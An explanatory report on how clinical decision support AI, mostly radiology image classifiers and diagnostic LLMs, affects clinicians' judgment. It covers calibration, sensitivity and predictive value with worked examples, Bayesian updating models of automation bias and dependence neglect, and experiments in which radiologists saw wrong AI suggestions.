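# AI that ranks diagnoses, suggests treatment and flags scans: how it changes clinicians' decisions, and how it is governed

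## What the systems do and how reading accuracy is measured

A clinical decision support system (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a diagnosis or treatment decision. It may rank possible diagnoses, estimate a risk, suggest a drug or mark a spot on a scan, and the clinician then decides what to do. Researchers built early systems in the 1970s from hand-written rules and tables. Most medical AI sold today scores images instead, and in the past few years clinicians have also begun typing cases into large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in prose. Much of the evidence on how these systems affect clinicians' judgment comes from radiology, because it has the most products and because radiologists have counted their own misses and false alarms for decades, which provides a baseline for the software.

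### Kinds of output

A ranked differential is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, ordered from most to least likely. INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program from the 1970s, made its list from a table. For each disease and finding, the table held one number for how strongly the finding points to the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have the finding. The program added points for findings that were present, subtracted points for expected findings that were absent, and sorted the diseases by total. A doctor could in principle trace every position in the list back to the table.

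An LLM produces a similar-looking list in a very different way. The clinician pastes in a written case, and the model generates its answer a word or word fragment at a time, using probabilities learned from its training text, with no table to inspect. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) says LLMs have revived interest in diagnostic support because they can work from ordinary clinical narrative, but warns that their output can be fluent and convincing even when the details of the case do not support it.

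A risk score is a single number, such as a hospital patient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the next few hours. A statistical model usually calculates it from vital signs and laboratory results. Treatment suggestions range from a one-line rule, such as reducing a dose if kidney function falls below a certain level, to several paragraphs from an LLM.

The usual tool for flagging scans is an image classifier. Developers train a neural network on many thousands of labelled images, adjusting it until its scores separate diseased from healthy scans. CheXNet, a pneumonia detector from 2017, was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The trained classifier scores each new scan, or each region of it, and the software compares the score with a chosen threshold. If the score is above the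 threshold, the software shows the radiologist a flag, such as a circle, heat map or alert. Scans below the threshold get no flag, so one that fell just short looks the same as one that scored near zero unless the product also displays the raw score.

Works in Progress explains that most of these models also look for one finding in one type of image, so a department that wants wide coverage has to run dozens of them. When a lung-nodule detector flags nothing, that result is therefore no evidence about rib fractures.

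Software can use the same score to reorder the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist, so that a suspected brain haemorrhage moves to the front. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a hospital deployment in which reordering cut the mean time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for scans that showed a clot in the lung's arteries. It also cites a simulation with chest X-rays, where the average wait for a collapsed lung fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes but the longest wait could go up unless the designers added safeguards. A longer maximum wait is to be expected, because a collapsed lung that the classifier misses now sits behind every scan it flagged.

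### Why an LLM's ranking is not a probability

Suppose an LLM prints "pulmonary embolism, 70%" at the top of its list. For the number to mean what a clinician will take it to mean, about 70 of every 100 patients who get that figure should turn out to have a pulmonary embolism. A system whose numbers hold up in this way is calibrated. Nothing about the way an LLM works guarantees it. How readily a diagnosis follows a description in text is a different quantity from how often the disease occurs in patients who fit the description, and published case reports, for one, lean heavily towards the rare and strange. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, put the point in their subtitle: "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". (Pre-test probability is the chance of disease before a test result comes in.)

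One can also just ask the model how sure it is. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, did this with six models and 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model first answered a question and then, in a second prompt, rated the answer from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the answers into bins by stated confidence and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

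$$ECE=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|acc(B_m)-conf(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin, $n$ is the total number of answers, $acc$ is the share of correct answers in the bin and $conf$ is the bin's average confidence. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of the 100 answers in a bin and gets 80 right, that bin has a gap of 0.10.

Higher accuracy did not always mean better calibration. Gemini 2.5 answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, second only to GPT-5 at 91.1%, but its overconfidence put it fifth of six on calibration, with an ECE of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right less often (88.6%) but had the lowest ECE, 0.060. In some cases, the subject affected calibration more than the model did. Averaged over the models, ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. All six models are well behind today's, and a four-option exam question is much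 more clear-cut than a real patient's case.

Calibration is still a problem in newer models. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on telling apart four blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude had the larger calibration error, 0.251 against 0.083, although an earlier model from the same vendor had been the best calibrated on exam questions. The two models' Brier scores, which measure overall probability error, were too close to separate them. Calibration therefore seems to need checking for each model on each task. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark in which models must divide 100% among four candidate diagnoses, found that several models gave a large share to clinically unacceptable diagnoses, sometimes in lists that also included a plausible one.

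Designers can respond to poor calibration by hiding the percentages. *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.275, and its calibration is weakest for the most critical conditions. Its interface therefore ranks diagnoses and gives each a severity label, but shows no prominent percentage. It still shows a bar whose length is proportional to the model's value. This seems to solve only part of the problem, since a reader can still take a long bar to mean "very likely".

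### When the reader sees the output

A software flag can reach a radiologist at different moments. In concurrent reading, it is on the screen from the start. In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the scan unaided and forms an opinion before switching the marks on. In triage, the software sorts the scans before anyone opens one, so a radiologist who finds a case at the top of the urgent list already knows that it raised an alert. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* also describes a check that compares the radiologist's finished report with the software's findings and raises an alert only where the two disagree.

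An opinion that a radiologist forms after seeing the flag is no longer independent of it (the pull of a value seen beforehand is called anchoring). Second-reader use preserves an unaided opinion but requires a second look at the scan. A finding about concurrent marks may therefore not hold for second-reader marks, or vice versa, even with identical software.

Breast screening used second opinions long before AI. In many European programmes, two readers independently judge every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, a practice called double reading. If they disagree, a third reader or a joint discussion settles the matter, which is called arbitration. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads alone. A second reader can catch cancers that the first missed, and arbitration can overturn recalls that a lone reader would have made. Works in Progress reports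 a review of ten trials and seventeen studies in which double reading found more cancers with slightly fewer recalls, while the computer aids of the time found no more cancers and raised recalls by ten percent. Those aids were older software, so the review is better evidence for a second human reader than against current AI.

AI can be added to double reading in several ways. In one arrangement, it replaces the second reader when its result agrees with the first reader's, and a second human reads all other cases. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a simulation on more than 280,000 past mammography examinations found that this could remove up to 87% of second human readings with no loss of screening performance. Nearly all screening mammograms are normal, and a reader and a decent classifier will agree on most of them, which helps explain the high figure. In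 another arrangement, two humans read as usual, and an arbitrator reviews any case that both passed but the AI flagged.

American radiologists record their verdict on a mammogram in the categories of BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete: the reader needs more images, or earlier ones to compare |
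| 1 | Negative |
| 2 | Benign finding |
| 3 | Probably benign, with at most a 2% chance of cancer; usually a follow-up after six months |
| 4 | Suspicious, with a chance between 2% and 95%; biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer, 95% or more |
| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already proved |

At a first screening read, the reader mostly chooses between 0, meaning the woman is called back, and 1 or 2, meaning she goes home until the next round. To count right and wrong answers, researchers have to choose a cutoff on the scale and count every score beyond it as positive. Moving the cutoff changes the results even if the readers' scores stay the same.

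### The accuracy measures, with 10,000 women

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women screened for breast cancer, 60 have the disease. An AI system flags mammograms that may show cancer. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, is 80%, so it flags 48 of the 60 cancers and misses 12. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it does not flag, is 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,940 healthy women, or 497. The radiologist therefore receives 545 flags, of which 48 are correct. This share, about 9%, is the positive predictive value.

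Now run the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 10,000 cases of which 5,000 are cancers.

| | Screening (60 cancers) | Test set (5,000 cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a flag | 48 | 4,000 |
| Cancers without a flag | 12 | 1,000 |
| Healthy cases with a flag | 497 | 250 |
| Healthy cases without a flag | 9,443 | 4,750 |
| Share of flags that are cancers | 8.8% | 94.1% |
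| Share of unflagged cases that are cancers | 0.13% | 17.4% |

In both columns, a flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 16, because cancers are 16 times as likely to be flagged as healthy cases (80% versus 5%). In screening, the odds start at about 1 to 166 and rise to about 1 to 10, while in the test set they start even and rise to 16 to 1.

Clinicians are not good at estimating the chance of disease before testing. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), 553 clinicians estimated the chance of breast cancer before testing in a case where it was 0.2 to 0.3%, and their median estimate was 5%. A clinician who starts from 5% and applies the factor of 16 correctly gets 46%, whereas starting from 0.25% gives the right answer of about 4%.

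Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the system flag more cancers and more healthy women. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy cases flagged at each threshold. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. The screening example contains 60 × 9,940 = 596,400 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, and a system with an AUC of 0.90 puts about 537,000 of them in the right order.

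The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, so it is useful for comparing studies, but a department cannot use it to predict how many false flags to expect. Researchers can also compute it for human readers, from graded ratings of suspicion. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* summarises a prostate MRI study in which 61 readers assessed 360 examinations, and their AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916 with AI. Sensitivity and specificity at a given cut-off are much closer to what a patient would want to know. At one cut-off on the prostate equivalent of BI-RADS, AI raised the readers' sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%.

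All of these measures need a reference standard, which is what a study counts as the correct answer. In screening, establishing it takes time, because nobody knows about the 12 missed cancers on the day of the scan. Some of them surface later as interval cancers, which doctors find between screening rounds, and a study that ends before then will report a sensitivity that is too high.

### Enriched test sets

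At a rate of 60 cancers per 10,000 mammograms, a radiologist would have to read about 167 mammograms to see one cancer. Few radiologists will do that for an experiment, so researchers use an enriched test set, which contains far more disease than real practice does. In one chest X-ray study in the same review, 30 radiologists and residents read 120 images, 60 of which showed a malignant nodule.

The predictive value of a flag in such a test set has no bearing on practice, and the effect on the reader is harder to correct for. When half the cases are cancers, going along with every flag is close to the best policy, and participants may well pick this up during the session. In screening, the same habit would recall 545 women to find 48 cancers. In the test set, 17% of the cases without a flag are cancers, so a reader who relaxes when no flag appears will do visibly badly. In screening, the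 figure is about one in 790. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year with this system would meet perhaps six cancers that it failed to flag, and would hear about them months later, if at all. A laboratory study can show that a missing flag changes a reader's verdict on a given scan, but it can't easily show how often that happens after a year of working with software that seldom flags a scan and is mostly correct.

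Works in Progress describes a study that compared 27 mammographers' accuracy on a standard test set with their accuracy on real screening films and found essentially no correlation. With so few readers, and few cancers in each reader's clinical record, the study could have missed a moderate correlation by chance. Still, the result gives little support for assuming that readers who do well in the laboratory also do well in the clinic.

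### Current use

Three quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI, up from 69% in 2024, and 58% use it to help radiologists pick out features on scans. These figures come from a 2025 census that every clinical director of a UK radiology department answered. The census was published in June 2026 and is reported in the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*.

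A department may use AI without every radiologist there using it daily. In a teleradiology company's 2025 survey of 708 radiologists in 50 countries, 57% did not use AI routinely, according to HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists*. Among 215 members of the US Society of Breast Imaging, about 47% had implemented AI for cancer detection, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*.

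The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices on its list by September 2026, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Radiology accounted for 76.5% of the 1,430 authorizations up to the end of 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from the lead author's own company. The press release says that authorizations do not measure use.

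LLM tools have spread much faster, and mostly outside radiology. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions, had 355 active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinical decisions were the subject of 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis made up 13.9%. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports a much higher share for treatment and management, at 33.1% of physicians' queries. In June 2026 the average active user sent 39.5 queries, which makes about 28 million in total. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, and the company supplied the data.

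Surveys give an even higher number, but they count more kinds of AI use. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* reports that 81% of 1,692 physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association in early 2026 said they used AI in their practice, compared with 38% in 2023. Those uses include software that writes up notes. Summarising medical research was one of the more common uses, at 39%. Neither the survey nor the OpenEvidence logs record what a physician decided before asking, or whether the answer changed that decision.

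## Theory of how a clinician combines an AI probability with their own judgment

In the screening example, a flag multiplied the odds of cancer by 16. That step is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives:

$$\text{odds after the evidence}=\text{odds before}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

Odds are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence turns up in patients with the disease as in patients without it. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

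The right likelihood ratio depends on what the clinician already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 patients. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. If they instead look at the same X-ray and always flag the same patients, the second flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%. Most real pairs will fall somewhere in between, and the clinician can't tell from the screen how much the errors overlap.

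### The updating equation

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use an equation that can describe both correct reasoning and several kinds of mistake. They adapted it from the economist David Grether, who proposed it in 1980 to study errors in probability judgments. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and each piece of evidence then gets a weight:

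$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\cdot\log LR_{AI}+d\cdot\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the probability of disease from the radiologist's own reading, $LR_{AI}$ is the likelihood ratio of the AI's output, and $p$ is the radiologist's final probability. If $b$ and $d$ are both 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist has already seen, the equation is Bayes' rule.

A reader overweights the AI if $b$ is greater than $d$, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation bias, and underweights it if $b$ is less than $d$, which they call automation neglect. Most medical writers use "automation bias" for following a wrong suggestion, whatever the cause. Overweighting and underweighting are relative here, so a reader with both weights at 0.5 favours neither source but ends up with a probability too close to 50%.

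Radiologists can also use the wrong likelihood ratio for an AI's score. A radiologist and an image classifier examine the same image, so a shadow that made the radiologist suspicious has probably raised the AI's score too. A high score therefore partly repeats evidence the radiologist has already considered. Signal dependence neglect means treating the score as independent evidence, with the likelihood ratio it would have for someone who had never seen the scan.

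### A worked example

A radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 20%. Across all scans, the AI's output for this X-ray is 4 times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones (a likelihood ratio of 4). Among scans that look like this one to her, it is only 1.5 times as common. She orders a follow-up if the chance of disease is above 30%, which is sensible if missing the disease is about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up.

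| How she uses the AI | Odds | Probability | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.25 | 20% | No |
| Correctly | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% | No |
| Allows for the overlap, half weight ($b=0.5$) | 0.25 × √1.5 = 0.31 | 23% | No |
| Treats it as independent | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Treats it as independent, half weight ($b=0.5$) | 0.25 × √4 = 0.5 | 33% | Yes |

In the last row, the radiologist gives the AI only half the weight she gives herself. A colleague might call her sceptical. She still orders a follow-up that the evidence doesn't justify, and she would have made the right decision without the AI. ("Right" refers to the evidence at the time, as 27 of every 100 such patients do have the disease.)

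Underweighting alone cannot make decisions worse. If the likelihood ratio is correct and $d$ is 1, an underweighting reader moves in the right direction but stops short of the correct probability. Whenever that partial move crosses the threshold, the full move would have crossed it too, so every decision that changes should have changed. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any threshold. Some other decisions stay the same when they should have changed. The result does not hold for overweighting. With $b=2$ and the correct ratio of 1.5, the radiologist goes from 20% to 36%, past the correct 27%.

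It also fails if $d$ is not 1. Some readers might discount their own reading once an AI score appears, which pulls them towards 50%. With $d=0.5$, a reader at 20% would move to 33% after seeing an uninformative score.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that with dependence neglect, for any positive weights $b$ and $d$, some combinations of evidence will cause the AI to make the reader's decision worse. In the example, a weight of about 0.29 would cancel the error exactly, but another scan would need a different weight. Sometimes no positive weight works, because the reader moves in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a disease and the AI gives one of them a 40% chance. That score should raise the estimate of someone who has not seen the scan. But suppose the radiologist has seen a dense shadow on it and puts the chance at 70%, and the AI normally gives such shadows 80%. The 40% score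 should then lower her estimate, but she will raise it if she treats the score as independent evidence.

Underweighting and dependence neglect can partly offset each other. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model yes-or-no decisions and find that too little trust may compensate for double-counting, so the best level of trust depends on the AI and the task. They also find that a more capable AI can make a worker who double-counts less accurate. Training that simply encourages clinicians to trust an accurate system could therefore make their decisions worse. In the example, raising $b$ from 0.25 to 0.5 without fixing the double-counting would move the radiologist's probability from 26%, which is nearly right, to 33%. Agarwal and colleagues' estimates from an experiment with 227 radiologists, $b=0.26$ and $d=0.88$ with dependence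 neglect, would put her probability just under 30%.

All of this assumes that the clinician's initial probability is accurate. The clinicians who greatly overestimated the chance of breast cancer before testing would have been wrong before they saw any AI output.

### Do people follow this equation?

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) presents evidence that the equation has the wrong form, at least for simple recommendations. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the recommendations.) In the experiment, 377 US residents looked at photos of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. They then received an AI recommendation, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimates. This gave 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the recommendation.

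A rule of Grether's type captured 42% of the predictable variation in the revisions, while two rival rules each captured about 91%. Under the simpler rival, people whose estimate already agrees with the AI don't move, and people who disagree move part of the way toward 50%. The rules differ most when the AI contradicts someone who is nearly certain. With the weights Kovach and colleagues estimated, a participant who thinks there is a 2% chance that someone is over 21, and is then told by the AI "more likely over 21", should move to about 8% under the Grether-type rule and 29% under the simpler rival. On average, participants made their largest revisions when the AI contradicted an extreme view. Telling some of them how often the AI was right made little difference.

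Kovach and colleagues' participants were members of the public guessing ages, and the AI gave them no probability, whereas the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw percentages. The participants also varied a lot. When Kovach and colleagues compared the three rules for each participant separately, the Grether-type rule fitted best for 38%, more than either rival. They also reanalysed the radiologists' data and found suggestive signs of the same large revisions when a confident AI prediction contradicted a confident reader. It seems best to treat $b$ and $d$ as a summary of average behaviour, and to be more careful with them for products that show a flag without a number.

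### How much the AI and the reader overlap

If readers ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, a hospital might do better by hiding the AI's output from them, or by letting the AI decide alone. Amin and colleagues built a model to work out when. In the model, the world contains many small, independent cues about some quantity. The human averages the cues she has, and the AI averages the cues it has. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has:

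$$\lambda=\frac{\text{AI cues the human already has}}{\text{all AI cues}}$$

More cues mean a more precise estimate. Write $\tau_0$ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ for the human's precision and $\tau_A$ for the AI's. The average squared errors are then:

$$\text{human alone}=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H}\qquad\text{AI alone}=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A}$$

Let $T$ be the sum of the three precisions. A human who uses the AI but ignores the overlap then has an average squared error of:

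$$\frac{1}{T}+2\lambda\cdot\frac{\tau_A}{T^{2}}$$

The first term in the last formula is the error if the two sources were independent. The second is the extra error caused by their overlap, both because they provide less new information together and because the information they share is counted twice.

If all three precisions are 1, the human and the AI each have an error of 0.50 when working alone. The table gives the error when they work together at three levels of overlap, then shows how the best arrangement changes if only the AI improves.

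| Overlap | Error if the human allows for overlap | Error if the human ignores it | Best arrangement as a weak AI becomes strong, if the human ignores overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | 0.42 | 0.43 | Human with AI, then AI alone |
| Medium (0.67) | 0.46 | 0.48 | Human alone, then human with AI, then AI alone |
| High (0.85) | 0.48 | 0.52 | Human alone, then AI alone |

With an overlap below one half, most of the AI's cues are new to the human, and even a weak AI helps. Above one half, a weak AI does harm, because the double-counting outweighs the little it adds. It starts to help only when $\tau_A$ exceeds $(2\lambda-1)(\tau_0+\tau_H)$. For the medium overlap in the table, that happens at 0.68, and the AI alone becomes the best choice at about 1.10, so the range in which the two should work together is narrow. The range disappears completely when the overlap reaches

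$$\bar\lambda=\frac12+\frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)}$$

which is 0.75 here. A human who allowed for the overlap would never do worse with the AI, at any level.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, AI alone eventually performs best at every level of overlap. This conclusion depends on the overlap staying the same as the AI improves, which they show is roughly true if a better AI collects more cues at random from the same pool. An AI that gains access to a new type of scan or to patients' records draws on a different pool, so its overlap with the clinician could go up or down.

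The model also greatly simplifies diagnosis. It assumes that the unknown quantity follows a bell curve, although a patient either has a disease or does not. Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so a missed cancer is penalized no more than a false alarm. The model also assumes that the human knows exactly how precise she and the AI are and that her only mistake is ignoring overlap, which means $b=d=1$ in the updating equation. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI far less weight than that. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work, so the cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.75 shouldn't be used to decide which products to buy.

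A classifier that sees only the X-ray probably duplicates much of what a radiologist knows, because the radiologist sees the same X-ray as well as the patient's history. Making the classifier more accurate at findings the radiologist already recognises would help much less than expected from its test scores. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss.

### When the AI changes what the reader sees

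The theory so far assumes that the clinician forms her own opinion of the scan, uninfluenced by the AI, and then combines it with the AI's probability. Psychologists have described several ways in which the AI's output, or lack of output, could affect how she reads the scan.

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen value on a later estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in a 1974 article on rules of thumb in judgment, in which even a number from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates of an unrelated quantity. In the updating equation, a meaningless number has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the estimate of anyone who gives their own reading full weight. Anchoring can also reduce the AI's influence. A radiologist who has already settled on 20% may stay close to it after seeing the AI's score, which would look like underweighting the score.

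Some radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues read the same X-ray several times, at least two weeks apart, so an AI score seen in one session could have anchored their later readings. These radiologists moved towards an AI score when it was on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session. The score's influence therefore does not seem to last for weeks, but this is little evidence about its effect in the first minute after it appears.

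Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). *Black Box Warning* cites an example of commission in which clinicians reading electrocardiograms accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

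The updating equation can explain some omissions. In the screening example, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21 (20% of cancers get no flag, compared with 95% of healthy cases), and a reader who overweights it will dismiss a shadow that deserved a biopsy. But she may also look less carefully, and adjusting $b$ or $d$ would not help if she never looked at the part of the scan with the cancer. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop searching for evidence to confirm it, an effect that is reportedly strongest when the system calls a case normal. The article adds that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

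Incomplete searches are also common without AI. In more than a third of the cancers they miss, radiologists do not look directly at the area around the cancer, according to eye-tracking research cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. In other cases, the reader notices the abnormality but dismisses it, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. Readers can miss even large objects when they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a study in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and about 83% failed to notice a gorilla that the researchers had inserted, 48 times the size of an average nodule.

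### Rare diseases and early stopping

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Radiology researchers were the first to raise the concern, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues then brought it into research on visual attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, lowering the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

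Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 positive and 50 negative mammograms to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, slowly enough to leave the overall cancer rate almost unchanged. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, half of them positive. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the later session. The two settings also differed in other ways, so the rarity of cancer in routine work may not explain the whole gap.

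Older research on vigilance asked people to watch for brief signals, which a moment's inattention could make them miss. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so missed findings need a different explanation. The usual one is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner. They may also get into the habit of pressing the "normal" button. The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, in which the only success came from adding short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback. This also increased false alarms.

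Some of the prevalence effect is good reasoning. When a disease is rarer, Bayes' rule requires stronger evidence before a recall, so a reader who follows it will miss a larger share of cancers and recall fewer healthy women. A higher miss rate alone therefore doesn't show that readers stopped looking too soon.

An AI that flags scans can make the problem worse, because cancer is even rarer among the scans it does not flag. A radiologist could start to search those scans less thoroughly just because she almost never finds anything in them, even if she has no opinion of the software.

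### Telling the explanations apart

A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI failed to flag might have given the AI too much weight, counted its evidence twice, anchored on a low score or stopped searching too soon. The miss looks the same in the data in each case, so to tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one part of the situation and see whether the errors change.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
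|---|---|
| Underweighting alone | Some decisions fail to improve, but the AI does not reduce average accuracy in any group of cases that share the same evidence |
| Dependence neglect | The harm shrinks when an equally accurate AI uses information the reader has not seen, such as a blood test |
| Anchoring | A score that readers know to be random still pulls their estimates |
| Reduced search when there is no flag | Readers spend less time on unflagged scans and do not look at the missed cancer, even when the disease rate stays the same |
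| Prevalence effect | Misses rise as the disease becomes rarer, with or without AI |

Another possible explanation is fear of being sued for a missed diagnosis. A radiologist with that worry might raise her estimate when the AI's probability is higher than hers and ignore the AI otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues ruled out a strict version of this explanation, because their radiologists lowered their estimates on average when the AI gave a disease a very low probability.

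If seeing the AI's marks early cuts people's search short, making them search before they see the marks should help. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared this arrangement with showing the marks from the start. People who searched first missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms. When the computer had marked the cancer correctly, however, they missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks at once. The overall improvement must therefore have come from cases where the computer was wrong or gave no mark, which fits the idea that early marks cut the search short. The extra misses on correctly marked cancers look more like people anchoring on their own first opinion, or giving the computer's marks too little weight.

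A mark on the image also draws the eye and hides some of the tissue, so it can affect a search even if the reader gives the computer's opinion no weight. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, avoided these effects by putting a written message next to the mammogram instead. If people still make more errors when the message is wrong, a mark on the image can't be the cause.

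## Experiments that show radiologists wrong AI suggestions

To measure how strongly an AI suggestion influences radiologists, researchers need cases where they know the suggestion is wrong. In these cases, a radiologist who copies the AI usually gives a different answer from one who works alone, whereas both give the same answer when the AI is right. Wrong suggestions are rare in routine screening, so researchers collect these cases in advance and mix them with cases the AI got right.

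Some researchers invent the wrong suggestions so that they can choose the size and direction of each error, but an invented error may look nothing like one from real software. Others run a working system on old scans with known outcomes and select its mistakes. These are real errors, but they may occur on difficult scans that radiologists would also get wrong unaided. The best comparison is therefore to have the same radiologists read the same scans with and without the AI, several weeks apart so that they forget their earlier answers.

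A radiologist who gives a good AI exactly the right weight will still accept some of its wrong suggestions, just as a doctor who relies on a good blood test will sometimes act on a false result. Lower accuracy on wrong suggestions therefore does not prove that the radiologist reasoned badly. A radiologist who ignored the AI would avoid this loss of accuracy but would also get no help from it. These experiments mostly measure how much the AI's errors reduce accuracy, and any benefit has to come from cases where the AI is right.

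### Invented suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system whose suggestions the researchers controlled. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Readers | Chose the correct category when the suggestion was right | Chose the correct category when it was wrong |
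|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced readers still chose the correct category in five or six of the 12 cases, compared with two or three for the inexperienced readers. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch calls it surprising that wrong suggestions affected even highly experienced readers. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. For these cases, their average score on the study's measure of bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

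The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers overstates the damage from wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how these readers would have scored alone. If they would have got 55% right, for example, then right suggestions added about 25 points and wrong ones took away about 35. The scoring was also strict. It counted choosing category 2 instead of 1 as an error, although the woman goes home either way. Choosing 3 instead of 4 is more serious, because it would replace a biopsy with a follow-up six months later.

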